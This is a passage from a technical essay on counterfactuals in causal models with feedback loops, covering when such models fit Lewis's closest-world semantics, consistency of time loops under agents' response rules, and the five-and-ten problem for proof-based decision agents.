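So if at least one variable were 1, none would be, which is absurd. The formula about the ring contains no "or" in an antecedent, but refuting it requires one. Halpern also showed that the refutation cannot avoid this, since all the other axioms hold in unique-solution models.

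For recursive models, Galles and Pearl's conclusion is right in a sense, but not for the reason they gave. Pearl told Halpern that he had meant to restrict Lewis's structures to recursive ones as well, though nobody had yet defined what a recursive Lewis structure was. Unique-solution models, however, are incomparable with closest-world structures, because the models allow the cycle and the structures allow reversibility to fail. The same is true of general models.

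Giving "or" a meaning within causal models might avoid the problem. Pearl's *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* does this with "imaging", which shifts probability among possible worlds. Other definitions depart from closest worlds even without loops. In Halpern and Pass's *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025), a counterfactual with the antecedent "X is not 0" is true if at least one suitable setting of X produces the consequent. Suppose Y copies X, both are 0, and their other possible values are 1 and 2. Then "if X were not 0, Y would be 1" and "if X were not 0, Y would be 2" are both true, which is impossible when there is a closest world where X is not 0.

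### Conditions for a match

Jiji Zhang proposed two conditions on causal models, which Halpern discusses at the end of his paper. In the form that later work uses, they are:

- *Solutionful*: every constant intervention leaves at least one solution in every context.
- *Solution-conservative*: if some solution after X←x has Y = y, then setting Y to y as well adds no new solutions.

The second condition reflects how ties work. If several worlds tie as the closest where X = x, and Y = y in some of them, then the ones where Y = y are exactly the closest worlds where both hold. The relief valve in the previous section violates this condition, because holding the valve closed adds a solution.

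A model meets both conditions if and only if it satisfies the counterparts of the axioms in one of Lewis's lists. But every unique-solution model meets both, including the ring. The conditions are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a closest-world structure, and the gap again comes from statements containing "or".

Fang and Zhang (2023), in *A Characterization of Lewisian Causal Models*, closed it. They call a model Lewisian if some closest-world structure satisfies the same formulas, and they proved that a model is Lewisian exactly if it meets Zhang's two conditions and two more:

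- *Solution-determinate*: without any intervention, there is exactly one solution in each context.
- *Solution-transitive in cycles*: take a series of interventions in which each leaves some solution that already satisfies the next one, and the last leaves some solution that satisfies the first. Then the first must also leave some solution that satisfies the last.

The ring fails the last condition. The intervention X₁←1 leaves a solution with X₂ = 1, X₂←1 leaves one with X₃ = 1, and X₃←1 leaves one with X₁ = 1. The condition therefore requires X₁←1 to leave a solution with X₃ = 1, but its only solution has X₃ = 0.

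Fang and Zhang prove that the conditions suffice by building the ordering from the solutions. They count a solution after X←x as at least as close as any other solution in which X = x, whatever intervention produced it. The condition on cycles prevents these comparisons from making any other world as close as the solutions that should be closest.

Fang and Zhang conclude that the models that fit Stalnaker's logic, where there is always a single closest world, are exactly the unique-solution models without a cycle of counterfactual dependence. This class includes all the recursive models and also some nonrecursive ones, such as Halpern's earlier ring with the values 0, 1 and 2, in which an influence stops after one step.

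The second consequence is that a more natural class of models includes all the Lewisian ones and others, and its logic guarantees only weak centering. Full centering makes "if P were true, Q would be true" follow whenever P and Q are both actually true. Requiring a single solution before any intervention guarantees full centering. Without that requirement, it can fail, as in the earlier case where A is actually 2 and B is 1, but "if A were 2, B would be 1" is false on the all-solutions reading. Requiring a single solution at the start but allowing several after an intervention seems arbitrary for a feedback system that can rest in more than one state.

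### The switch model

The original switch model is solution-conservative and solution-determinate, but it is not solutionful, because A←1 leaves no solution. Setting B to 0 as well gives the solution (1, 0, 1), so that world must be available, and we can't account for the missing solution by leaving out every world where A is 1. If there are finitely many worlds, some world must be closest among those where A is 1, so A←1 should have a solution.

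If we delete the value 1 from A's range, the model becomes Lewisian. The following ordering gives the right answer for all 27 ways of setting none, some or all of the three variables:

| Order of closeness to (0, 0, 0) | Worlds (A, B, C) |
|---|---|
| 1st | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2nd | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3rd | (0, 1, 1) |
| 4th | (0, 0, 1) |
| 5th, tied | (2, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 1) |
| 7th, tied | (2, 0, 1) and (2, 1, 0) |

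For example, the closest world with C = 1 is (0, 1, 1), which is the solution after C←1. The closest worlds with A = 2 are the two tied ones. The tie again has little to do with overall resemblance, since (2, 0, 0) would be closer by that measure.

A model can have several solutions and still fit closest-world semantics, and having a single solution for every intervention doesn't guarantee that it fits. To use Lewis's logic on a model with loops, one has to check the four conditions, and counting solutions only partly settles whether they hold.

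### Cycles of dependence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* gives Lewis's definition of causal dependence. If c and e are distinct events that both occurred, e causally depends on c if and only if e would not have occurred without c. In the ring, where all three variables are actually 0, X₂ = 0 depends on X₁ = 0, X₃ = 0 depends on X₂ = 0, and X₁ = 0 depends on X₃ = 0.

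Zhang, Lam and De Clercq (2013), in *A peculiarity in Pearl's logic of interventionist counterfactuals*, found that reversibility rules out cycles of dependence of length two but not longer ones. Suppose X and Y are both actually 0, setting X to 1 would make Y equal 1, and setting Y to 1 would make X equal 1. Reversibility then implies that Y is 1 without any intervention, which contradicts its actual value of 0. So despite its name, reversibility implies that if Y depends on X, X does not depend on Y. It does not rule out the ring, because no two variables in the ring depend on each other.

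Zhang and colleagues conclude that Pearl's logic is either too weak or too strong, because it excludes circles of two events that depend on each other but not longer circles. If events cannot depend on each other in a circle, the logic should exclude the longer circles too. Otherwise, it is hard to see why it should exclude circles of two.

With more than two values per variable, the boundary looks even less natural. In the loop X = Y, Y = −X, changing either variable from 0 to anything else changes the other, so in ordinary language X = 0 and Y = 0 depend on each other. Reversibility permits this because setting X to 1 makes Y equal −1, but setting Y to −1 makes X equal −1 instead of 1.

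### Do loops with unique solutions model real causation?

Halpern feels that unique-solution models with loops are not good models of causality, because it is hard to verify that such a model has a unique solution after every intervention, he knows of no interesting real situation that such a model captures, and these models permit cycles of dependence. He concedes that pressure and volume in physics depend on each other, but thinks that adding time may well give a recursive model of any particular case. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) similarly suggests that a different and arguably better choice of variables often removes the loop. Halpern expects the loops that arise in practice to fit Lewis's framework, with ties where there are several solutions.

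The second reason seems too strong. The earlier market model of quantity and price, with slopes b₁ and b₂, has a loop, yet every intervention leaves one solution unless b₁b₂ = 1. The model usually fits a closeness ordering as well. If we raise the price by 1 above its equilibrium, the quantity changes by b₁. If we then set the quantity to that value instead, the price is b₁b₂ above equilibrium. Each further round multiplies the deviation by b₁b₂, so we return to an earlier world only if b₁b₂ = −1. The loop X = Y, Y = −X is this exceptional case. The market model is therefore a reason not to dismiss all loops with unique solutions, though it supports Halpern's guess about which ones arise in practice.

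The difficulty of checking for unique solutions is also a weak reason. Saha and colleagues' contraction condition identifies many unique-solution models at once. Fang and Zhang's conditions also range over every intervention and are no easier to check.

The ring could be built from three logic gates. If someone holds X₁ at 1, the other two outputs settle at X₂ = 1 and X₃ = 0 within two steps, as the equations predict. When X₁ is released, the circuit may not return to (0, 0, 0). If all the gates update together, a single 1 travels around the ring forever. The counterfactuals about held variables are therefore accurate, but the unique solution without intervention describes only one of the circuit's possible behaviors. This gives Halpern's suspicion some basis, though the problem is more a missing description of time than a defect in the equations. The solutions' failure to behave like closest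 worlds is an objection only if one already thinks that counterfactuals must have a closeness ordering.

### Closest worlds without interventions

In *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals*, Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues (2025) try to use closest worlds where others usually use interventions. They describe each state by its facts and the causal rules that hold in it. One state is at least as close to the actual state as another if it keeps every actual rule that the other keeps and changes only facts that the other also changes. Making an antecedent true may involve dropping a rule, which is their version of what Lewis called a small miracle.

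The results differ from those of interventions even in simple cases. In one of their examples, a video-game character follows the rule that it jumps when a key is pressed, and nobody is pressing the key. "If the player pressed the key, the character would jump" is false, and only "might jump" is true, because the closest states include one where the rule no longer holds and the character stays put. The "would" statement becomes true if we add to the antecedent that the rule still holds.

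But this looseness is useful for defining actual causation. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. If Suzy had not thrown, the bottle might have survived, because in one of the closest states Billy's rock doesn't hit it, just as it actually didn't. If Billy had not thrown, the bottle would still have shattered. So only Suzy's throw is a cause. Aguilera-Ventura and colleagues prove that a definition along these lines agrees with Halpern's intervention-based definition whenever the causal graph has no loops.

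Their ordering does not reproduce the solutions of the switch model. For A = 2, it selects only (2, 0, 0), because (2, 1, 1) keeps the same rules but changes more facts. For A = 1, the equations for B and C cannot both hold. The closest worlds are (1, 0, 0) if we drop the equation for C, and (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) if we drop the equation for B. So if A were 1, B might be 0 or 1, but B and C would not both be 1.

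Halpern and Pass instead define causation for any framework that assigns truth values to counterfactuals. Roughly, P is a cause of Q if both are true, there is some true statement R such that Q would be false if R were true and P were false, and no statement weaker than P meets these conditions. They too restrict their causal models to recursive ones, and they prove that their definition agrees with Halpern's in the matching closest-world structures if R comes from a suitably limited set of statements.

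When worlds tie, this definition can disagree with Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition for models with loops. In the switch model without the value 1, A = 0 is a cause of B = 0 on the older definition, because B might be 1 if A were 2. Halpern and Pass require that B *would* be different. With the same limits on R, no true statement meets this requirement in the ordering above, because B = 0 in one of the two tied worlds and holding B or C at its actual value only favours that world. A = 0 is therefore not a cause of B = 0 on their definition.

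## Checking what happens when the agent may choose any response rule

The interventions so far have all set variables to constants, but an agent can also let its action depend on what it observes. For example, a driver approaching a junction may decide to stop if the light is red. A response intervention represents such a decision by replacing a variable's equation with a new rule that may depend on other variables. A constant intervention is the special case in which the rule does not depend on them.

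Unlike a constant intervention, a response intervention can add a dependency, and with it a loop that the original model did not have.

### An agent that sees an accurate prediction

Suppose an agent will choose between two acts, 0 and 1, and a predictor tells it beforehand which one it will choose. Let A be the act (not the A of the switch model) and P the prediction. If the prediction is always right, then

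P = A, A = f(P)

where f is the agent's rule. With two possible predictions and two possible acts, there are four rules:

| Rule | Equation for A | Solutions (P, A) | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| always 0 | A = 0 | (0, 0) | 1 |
| always 1 | A = 1 | (1, 1) | 1 |
| copy the prediction | A = P | (0, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 |
| negate the prediction | A = 1 − P | none | 0 |

If the agent's original rule is "always 0", the model is recursive and every constant intervention leaves one solution. But giving the agent a different rule can leave two solutions or none.

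Physicists know both problems from time travel. The grandfather antinomy is the case with no solution. *Equivalence of Grandfather and Information Antinomy Under Intervention* (Baumeler and Tselentis, 2020) illustrates it with a robot that travels into the past and takes its younger self apart, which prevents the trip. The information antinomy is the case with several solutions. For example, a time traveller brings back a proof that nobody ever thought of, and a different proof would have been equally consistent.

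The four numbers in the table add up to four, so the average is one solution per rule. Baumeler and Wolf (2015) derive a relation that explains this in *The space of logically consistent classical processes without causal order*. For one agent with two possible inputs and two possible outputs, the two constant rules together leave as many solutions as copying and negating together. Each constant rule leaves one solution, so copying and negating leave two in total, and if one of them leaves both, the other leaves none.

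### Missing and multiple solutions come together

Baumeler and Tselentis proved a general version of this for models with any number of agents, each of which sees an input and chooses a rule that turns it into an output. If every combination of rules leaves at least one solution, or every combination leaves at most one, then every combination leaves exactly one. So if any combination leaves no solution, some other combination leaves several, and vice versa. Baumeler, Costa and colleagues had already proved the "at least one" case in *Reversible time travel with freedom of choice* (2017).

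When there are finitely many possible outputs, a counting argument is enough. Suppose each agent independently picks its rule at random, with all rules equally likely. A combination of outputs is a solution if each agent's rule returns that agent's output when given the input the combination produces. For an agent with m possible outputs, the probability of this is 1/m. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that the combination is a solution, which is one divided by the number of combinations. The expected number of solutions is therefore exactly one. So if every choice of rules has at least one solution, every choice has exactly one. The same is true if every choice has at most one.

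Baumeler and Tselentis's own proof also covers infinitely many values, and it shows how to construct the rules that leave no solution or several solutions. It starts from the lemma that, under the theorem's assumption, no agent's input can depend on that agent's output when the other agents' outputs are fixed.

To see why, suppose it did. Let all the other agents use constant rules, and suppose that this agent would see *a* if it did x, and would see something different, *b*, if it did y. It can then adopt the following rule:

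- on seeing *a*, do y;
- on seeing anything else, do x.

Suppose the agent does *y* if it sees *a*, and *x* if it sees anything else. If it does *y*, it would have seen *b*, and if it does *x*, it would have seen *a*, so there is no solution. If we swap *x* and *y* in the rule, there are two solutions. The agent either sees *a* and does *x*, or sees *b* and does *y*. In the case of the visible prediction, the first rule negates the prediction and the second copies it.

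The rest of the proof removes the agents one at a time. By the lemma, the first agent's input depends only on what the others do. Once we fix its rule, its output also depends only on what they do, so we can substitute it into the other equations. For any given rules of the remaining agents, the smaller model has the same number of solutions as before, so the theorem's assumption still holds and we can apply the lemma again. When only one agent is left, its input is constant, so its rule determines its output and there is exactly one solution.

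With two agents, the lemma alone does not rule out every problem. If each agent sees an accurate prediction of the other's act, neither agent's input depends on its own output when the other's output is fixed. But there are two solutions if both agents copy their inputs, and none if one copies and the other negates. Baumeler, Costa and colleagues show that a two-agent model is safe under all rules only if at least one agent's input is constant, which in effect means that one agent acts first.

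### What the theorem assumes

Every agent must be able to adopt any function from its inputs to its outputs, whatever functions the other agents adopt. Every loop must also pass through an agent, so that deleting the arrows into the agents leaves no loops. Baumeler and Tselentis add the second condition because a contradictory loop elsewhere in the model would leave no solution, whatever the agents did.

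The switch model shows how the theorem fails without this condition. Suppose the value A = 2 is removed and an agent chooses A after seeing B. There is one solution if the agent always sets A to 0 or copies B, and none if it always sets A to 1 or does the opposite of B. No rule leaves several solutions, because the agent has no control over the loop between B and C.

The theorem also covers only deterministic models. Baumeler and Wolf give a probabilistic example with three agents in a ring. One toss of a fair coin decides whether every agent sees the previous agent's output or every agent sees its opposite. If all three agents copy what they see, there are two solutions in the first case and none in the second, so the average number of solutions is one. The average is also one for every other choice of rules, although neither case by itself always has exactly one solution. If the first case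 instead has probability 0.6, the average when all three copy is 1.2, and the "probabilities" of the outcomes add up to more than one. Baumeler and Wolf consider such exact balancing unnatural. Baumeler and Tselentis suspect that their theorem extends to probabilistic models that don't rely on exact balancing, but they have not proved this.

### Why testing constants is not enough

Unique-solution models have exactly one solution under every intervention that sets variables to constants, but they may not under response interventions. In Halpern's loop, X = Y and Y = −X, with the values −1, 0 and 1, suppose an agent controls X and sees Y. If it replaces the equation for X with X = −Y, the two equations are equivalent, and there are three solutions: (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, −1).

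If it instead adopts the rule X = f(Y) with f(0) = 1 and f(1) = f(−1) = 0, there is no solution:

| If X were | Y would be | and the rule would make X |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 |

This is the contradictory rule from the lemma, with x = 0 and y = 1. The agent has 27 possible rules. Twelve leave one solution, eight leave none, six leave two and one leaves three, so the average is again one. The original rule, X = Y, and the three constant rules are among the twelve that leave one solution. Setting X to a constant removes the loop, so a test that uses only constants cannot find the rules that leave no solution or several.

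Baumeler, Costa and colleagues relied too much on constants in the same way. They stated that a three-agent model is safe under all rules if, whenever we fix one agent's output, influence between the other two goes in at most one direction. Dourdent, Leitherer and colleagues (2026), in *What makes a causal loop consistent?*, give a counterexample. Let Pᵢ be what agent i sees and Aᵢ what it does:

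P₁ = A₃, P₂ = A₁, P₃ = A₂

Fixing any one agent's output breaks the ring, so influence runs in only one direction and the model passes the test. But with no output fixed, the model has two solutions if all three agents copy what they see, and none if one of them negates it instead.

The original proof seems to go wrong where it treats an agent's input as a single constant. Once A₃ is fixed, P₁ no longer depends on A₂, but it still depends on the value chosen for A₃. Dourdent and colleagues repair the test by replacing constants, which erase an agent's influence on the others, with response rules that preserve at least some of it.

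### A loop that always has one solution

Some loops do survive every choice of rules. Baumeler and Wolf (2015), in *Device-independent test of causal order and relations to fixed-points*, describe one with three agents, each of which sees 0 or 1 and does 0 or 1:

- P₁ = 1 exactly if A₃ = 1 and A₂ = 0
- P₂ = 1 exactly if A₁ = 1 and A₃ = 0
- P₃ = 1 exactly if A₂ = 1 and A₁ = 0

If all three agents copy what they see, these are the equations of Halpern's ring from the previous section, the unique-solution model that no closeness ordering can reproduce. Each agent now has four possible rules, which makes 64 combinations, and every one of them leaves exactly one solution. For example:

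| Rules | What the agents see | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| all copy | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| all negate | (0, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| 1 and 2 copy, 3 negates | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| 1 always does 1, 2 and 3 copy | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |

Each agent's act determines the direction of influence between the other two. For example, if agent 3 does 0, agent 2 sees what agent 1 does, while agent 1 sees 0 whatever agent 2 does. If agent 3 does 1, agent 1 sees the opposite of what agent 2 does, while agent 2 sees 0 whatever agent 1 does. Influence between any two agents can therefore run in either direction, but not in both at once.

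The simple ring, in which each agent sees the previous one's act, also passes this test for pairs, so the test doesn't distinguish the two models. Dourdent and colleagues found a condition that, when there are finitely many values, is necessary and sufficient for every choice of rules to leave exactly one solution. For any two different combinations of acts, some agent must see the same thing in both but act differently. A rule gives only one act for each thing an agent sees, so the two combinations can't both be solutions under the same rules. Every choice of rules therefore leaves at most one solution, and by Baumeler and Tselentis's theorem it leaves exactly one.

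In the simple ring, the combinations (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) fail this condition. Every agent sees 0 in the first and 1 in the second, so both are solutions if everyone copies. In Baumeler and Wolf's loop, every agent sees 0 in both, and no rule can give both 0 and 1 as the response to 0. If two combinations differ in only one or two acts, the one-way influence between pairs guarantees the condition. That leaves three other pairs of opposite combinations to check, such as (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 1), which meet the condition because agent 1 sees 0 both times but acts differently.

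Such loops are rare. With three agents and binary values, there are 4,096 models in which no agent's input depends directly on its own output. Of these, 744 are safe under all rules, and only 64 of the safe models make every agent's input depend on the other agents. According to Baumeler and Wolf, these 64 are all the same loop with the values relabelled. Three agents who each act once could not realize this loop in ordinary spacetime, because one of them would have to act before receiving any influence from the others. Dourdent and colleagues leave open what physical mechanism could produce such loops.

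The guarantee also depends on what the agents can observe. Suppose agents 2 and 3 copy, and agent 1 can see A₂ directly instead of P₁. Agent 2 then does 1 exactly when agent 1 does, so agent 1 sees an accurate prediction of its own act. If agent 1 negates what it sees, there is no solution.

### Does an agent really have every rule available?

If the agent in the first example cannot see the prediction, it can follow only the two constant rules, and each leaves one solution. The difficulty arises only when the agent can observe something that depends on its own action. People disagree about whether it can then adopt any rule it likes.

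Baumeler, Costa and colleagues think the agent should be able to choose any response rule. If someone can launch a billiard ball at any angle in an ordinary laboratory, they ask, what local mechanism could stop that person from doing so because a time loop exists elsewhere? Physicists call this the "no new physics" principle. Together with the lemma, it implies that nobody can send a signal to their own past, even if they can take part in a larger loop.

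One can also keep the loop and give up some of the rules. Dourdent, Simonov and colleagues (2025) attribute such a view to the physicist Igor Novikov in *Paradox-free classical non-causality and unambiguous non-locality without entanglement are equivalent*. In his view, events on a time loop are guaranteed to be consistent, so a time traveller can act freely only within the limits of consistency. They also cite David Lewis, who held that what someone can do depends on which facts are taken into account. An agent may be able to negate a prediction given only its abilities, but not given also that the prediction is accurate.

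If we exclude only the rules that have no solution, some of the remaining rules may still have several. The agent that sees its prediction can still copy it, which gives two solutions. In Halpern's loop, excluding the eight contradictory rules leaves seven that have several solutions. Baumeler and Tselentis's theorem no longer applies once rules are excluded, because it requires all the rules to be available.

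A more natural restriction is that responses must be continuous. Suppose P and A can be any number from 0 to 1, and a small change in the prediction never makes the agent's act jump. Then A = f(P) and P = A always have at least one solution, because the graph of f must meet the diagonal somewhere. Negating, A = 1 − P, has the solution 1/2, but copying, A = P, now has infinitely many solutions. Physicists found a similar pattern for billiard balls that pass through a wormhole and hit their younger selves. Every case they examined had a consistent path, since a glancing blow can send the younger ball into the wormhole at the angle needed to deliver that same blow. Some starting conditions allowed infinitely many such paths. Adding the contraction condition of Saha and colleagues would guarantee exactly one solution.

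Quantum models of time loops involve a similar choice. Baumeler, Costa and colleagues report that one leading model, based on post-selection (keeping only the runs with a particular outcome), generally restricts what people inside the loop can do. Deutsch's model allows every local operation by letting a looping bit be in a mixture of 0 and 1.

Restricting the rules is hard to justify when the agent is a computer program and the prediction is an ordinary message on a screen. A program that reads the message and does the opposite takes one line of code, and anyone could install it. In that case, we have to give up the equation P = A. A predictor might be right about every program that ignores or copies its message, but it cannot show an accurate prediction to a program that does the opposite. Anyone who writes P = A for a prediction the agent can see therefore needs to state which programs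 the equation covers.

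## Testing an agent that reasons about its own action by proof

An agent that knows its own source code may be able to prove what it will do in advance, without a predictor. Several researchers have described agents that choose by looking for proofs of statements such as "if I take action a, the payoff is u". The "if" in such a statement adds a premise and leaves all the equations in force, whereas an intervention replaces an equation. Because of this difference, an agent that makes no logical mistake can still take the worse of two actions.

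### Adding a premise instead of replacing an equation

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Let A be its act, 5 or 10 (again not the A of the switch model), and let U be the amount it gets. If the agent in fact takes the five, the equations are

A = 5, U = A

To find out what would happen if the agent took the ten, we can apply A←10, which replaces the equation A = 5 and makes [A←10](U = 10) true. Or we can keep both equations and ask whether U = 10 in every solution where A = 10. We write this as [ ](A = 10 ⇒ U = 10), where the empty brackets mean that we set nothing. The only solution has A = 5, so this formula is vacuously true, and so is any other formula with the premise A = 10.

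| Claim | Replacing A's equation | Adding a premise |
|---|---|---|
| taking the five pays 5 | true | true |
| taking the ten pays 10 | true | true, vacuously |
| taking the ten pays 0 | false | true, vacuously |

[A←a]φ always implies [ ](A = a ⇒ φ), because a solution in which A is already a remains a solution after A←a. The premise form, [ ](A = a ⇒ φ), can also hold when the intervention form does not. In a unique-solution model, the two forms agree about the action the agent takes but differ about the actions it does not take. An agent needs to know about those actions too if it wants to choose the best one.

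Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that conditional probabilities have the same problem. If the agent is certain that it won't take the ten, the probability of any payoff given A = 10 is 0/0. That error is at least obvious, unlike a vacuously true conditional, which looks like any other theorem.

### Why a proof search uses the premise form

In Slepnev's *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), a forum post, the agent and the world are both deterministic programs. The world program runs the agent program and returns a payoff. The agent tries to prove a statement of the form "A = a implies U = u" for each action a, then takes the action with the highest u.

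The proofs may use the agent's own source code, which fixes A as an equation does. Nothing removes the code when the agent considers a different action. □p means "p is provable", for example in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard axiom system for the whole numbers that can also describe programs and proofs. A statement is provable in PA exactly if it is true in every mathematical structure that satisfies the axioms. These structures serve as the solutions, and □(A = a → U = u) is the premise form.

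Soares and Fallenstein argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that intervening on A requires first finding the agent in the description of the world and representing its action by a single variable. If the world also contains a copy of the agent, intervening on one leaves the other unchanged, although two identical deterministic programs cannot act differently. A proof that starts from "this program outputs a" applies to every copy without anyone having to locate them first.

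### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant show how an agent choosing between the two bills can go wrong. The world program returns 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent spends a long time looking for a proof of "A = 5 → U = x, and A = 10 → U = y" for some x greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten. Surprisingly, the search succeeds if given enough time, so the agent takes the five.

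The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. If PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P. Let P be the statement "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

1. Suppose P is provable. Then the agent's search succeeds, and it takes the five.
2. U is then 5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the ten, so the second half of P is vacuously true.
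4. So if P is provable, P is true. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves this conditional.
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P. The agent finds a proof and takes the five.

Everything the agent has proved is true. Its mistake is to treat "if A = 10 then U = 0" as information about what it would get by taking the ten, when the statement is true only because the agent takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call a proof of such a statement a spurious proof. A longer search doesn't help, since it only makes the agent more certain to find the proof.

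They admit to cheating slightly, because this agent takes the five when it finds a proof and the ten by default. A fairer agent would accept a proof in favour of either action, so its choice would depend on which proof it found first. If it tried short proofs first, it would take the ten, since it is very easy to prove that the ten pays 10.

But the genuine proof isn't always the shorter one. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (updateless decision theory, which these agents were meant to make precise), Slepnev imagines adding a long computation to the part of the world program that handles the better action. A genuine proof has to include the steps of that computation, but a spurious proof can leave them out by showing that the program never reaches that part. If the long computation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent might well choose correctly, but on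 the basis of the spurious proof.

The same post describes a version in which a separate program supplies the proof and the agent checks it. The supplier looks for a proof that action 1 yields 5 and that any other action yields at most 5. It finds one, by Löb's argument. The agent verifies the proof, takes action 1 and gets 5 instead of 10. So an agent that accepts only valid proofs can still choose the worse action.

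### Taking any action the agent has ruled out

Vladimir Nesov suggested a repair, which Slepnev worked out in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). The agent follows three rules:

1. If PA proves that the agent will not take some action, take that action at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves A = a → U = u.
3. Take the action with the highest payoff found.

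As long as PA proves only truths, the agent never has to use the first rule. If PA proved "A is not 10", the agent would take the ten, making the proved statement false. The same applies to every other action, so PA can't prove that the agent won't take a particular action. It also can't prove two different payoffs for the same action, because together they would imply that the agent doesn't take it. PA can prove the real payoffs from the code of the world program alone, so those are the only payoffs it proves, and the agent takes the ten.

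We can work this out from outside, but the agent can't, because the argument assumes that PA proves only truths, which PA cannot prove about itself. Every action therefore remains open from the agent's point of view.

The repair has several drawbacks. To apply the first rule, the agent has to know that no proof exists, which no finite search can show in general. Slepnev therefore gives the agent an oracle, a hypothetical device that reports whether a statement is provable. *A model of UDT without proof limits* replaces the oracle with a second search. Once the agent has found a payoff for every action, with proofs of length at most L, it looks for proofs that it will not take some action, up to a far greater length such as 10^L. A spurious conditional and a genuine one about the same action together prove that the agent will not take that action, so the second search would catch the spurious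 conditional unless the proof of the genuine one was enormously long.

Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, finds it unsatisfying that the agent deliberately sabotages its knowledge of itself. It is also unclear whether an agent that could rewrite its own code would keep the rule. Yet he proves that agents of a certain simple type need the rule or something equivalent. These agents have an oracle and go through the possible payoffs of each action in a fixed order, recording the first provable one.

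Suppose the first payoff such an agent checks is 0 for the ten and 5 for the five. If PA proved that the agent will not take the ten, the agent would record 0 for the ten and 5 for the five, and so would not take the ten. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it proves that the agent will not take the ten. This argument requires that PA can prove the order in which the agent checks the payoffs.

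The danger disappears if the agent checks the highest possible payoff first for every action. An action that PA had ruled out would then seem to have that payoff, so the agent would take either a ruled-out action, which cannot happen if PA proves only truths, or one that really has the highest payoff. Benson-Tilsen proves that no other order guarantees the best action whatever the payoffs are.

Soares and Fallenstein use an agent of this kind, with no explicit rule about taking actions it has ruled out. For each outcome, from best to worst, it looks for an action that provably leads to that outcome, and it takes the first one it finds. But this procedure is reliable only when the agent applies it to itself. Suppose High, Med and Low have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and someone uses the procedure to find the best action for another program that always outputs Low. PA proves that this program doesn't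 output Med, so PA also proves "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3". If the procedure checks Med before High, it returns Med. The other program has no rule that would make it output Med when PA proves that it won't.

### Avoiding the comparison or adding chance

In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein considers an agent that doesn't compare payoffs. Once the agent proves that if it takes an action, it will achieve a fixed goal, such as a payoff of at least 7, it takes that action. This makes the premise of the conditional true, so the conclusion must be true too. In the five-and-ten problem, this agent can only take the ten.

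However, someone has to choose the goal, and with a goal of at least 3, the agent may take the five. A natural compromise is to give the agent a fallback action that it abandons only if it proves that another action is better. Fallenstein shows that comparing actions in this way brings the problem back. If the fallback is to take the ten, a spurious proof that taking the ten yields 1 leads the agent to take the five.

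Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent's uncertainty about its own action makes the conditional probabilities well defined but doesn't make them reasonable. People often suggest that a real agent always has some such uncertainty, since its hardware might fail. Such an agent may be sure that it will go left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It then expects that if it went right, it would be malfunctioning, with bad results. If that expectation is its only reason for going left, it has reasoned badly.

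The agent can instead try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, and learn from the results. This amounts to carrying out the intervention A←a at random, so the agent gets data about actions it would otherwise never take. But an unpredictable action can have different results from the same action taken regularly. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an applicant for a job as a security guard whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer could not foresee it or treats it as an anomaly, but an applicant whose code makes it steal routinely does not get the job. Random exploration measures the effect of setting the action to a constant, while the interviewer responds to the applicant's whole decision rule.

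### Testing provability against the axioms

Let x, y and w be any statements of arithmetic. An agent of this kind reads □(x → y) as "if x were true, y would be true", so we can check whether such conditionals obey Galles and Pearl's rules for counterfactuals.

| Rule | Translation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| composition | if □(x → w), then □(x ∧ w → y) exactly when □(x → y) | holds |
| effectiveness | □(x → x) | holds |
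| reversibility | if □(x ∧ w → y) and □(x ∧ y → w), then □(x → y) | can fail |

Effectiveness is trivial. Composition holds because it is a tautology once we remove the boxes, and PA proves all tautologies and everything that follows from its theorems. In general causal models, composition can fail because replacing an equation can create new solutions. Adding a premise never creates new solutions, so composition always holds here and is little evidence about whether the conditionals are causal.

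The premise form allows far more than composition does. If □(x → y), then □(x ∧ w → y) for any w. Adding an intervention, by contrast, can change the outcome. In the forest-fire model where either cause is enough, there is no fire if we prevent the lightning and nobody drops a match, but there is one if we also intervene to drop a match.

Without its boxes, reversibility fails in only one case, when x is true and y and w are both false. It therefore holds if PA can exclude that case, which means that

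□((x → y) ∨ (x → w))

This condition is sufficient for reversibility, but it is necessary only when both premises of reversibility are provable. □(p → q) implies that if □p then □q, but the converse is not valid. For example, suppose B and C can each be 0 or 1, and our axioms don't restrict them further. Let x be a tautology, y the statement B = 1 and w the statement C = 1. Then neither premise is provable, so reversibility holds even though the condition fails. When both premises are provable, x implies that y and w are either both true or both false, so proving from x that at least one of them is true is equivalent to proving y from x.

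Suppose instead that the axioms imply B = C and nothing more about the two variables. Both premises are then provable, but B = 1 is not, since both variables may be 0. Reversibility fails here, as it did after A←2 in the switch model, because there is a second solution.

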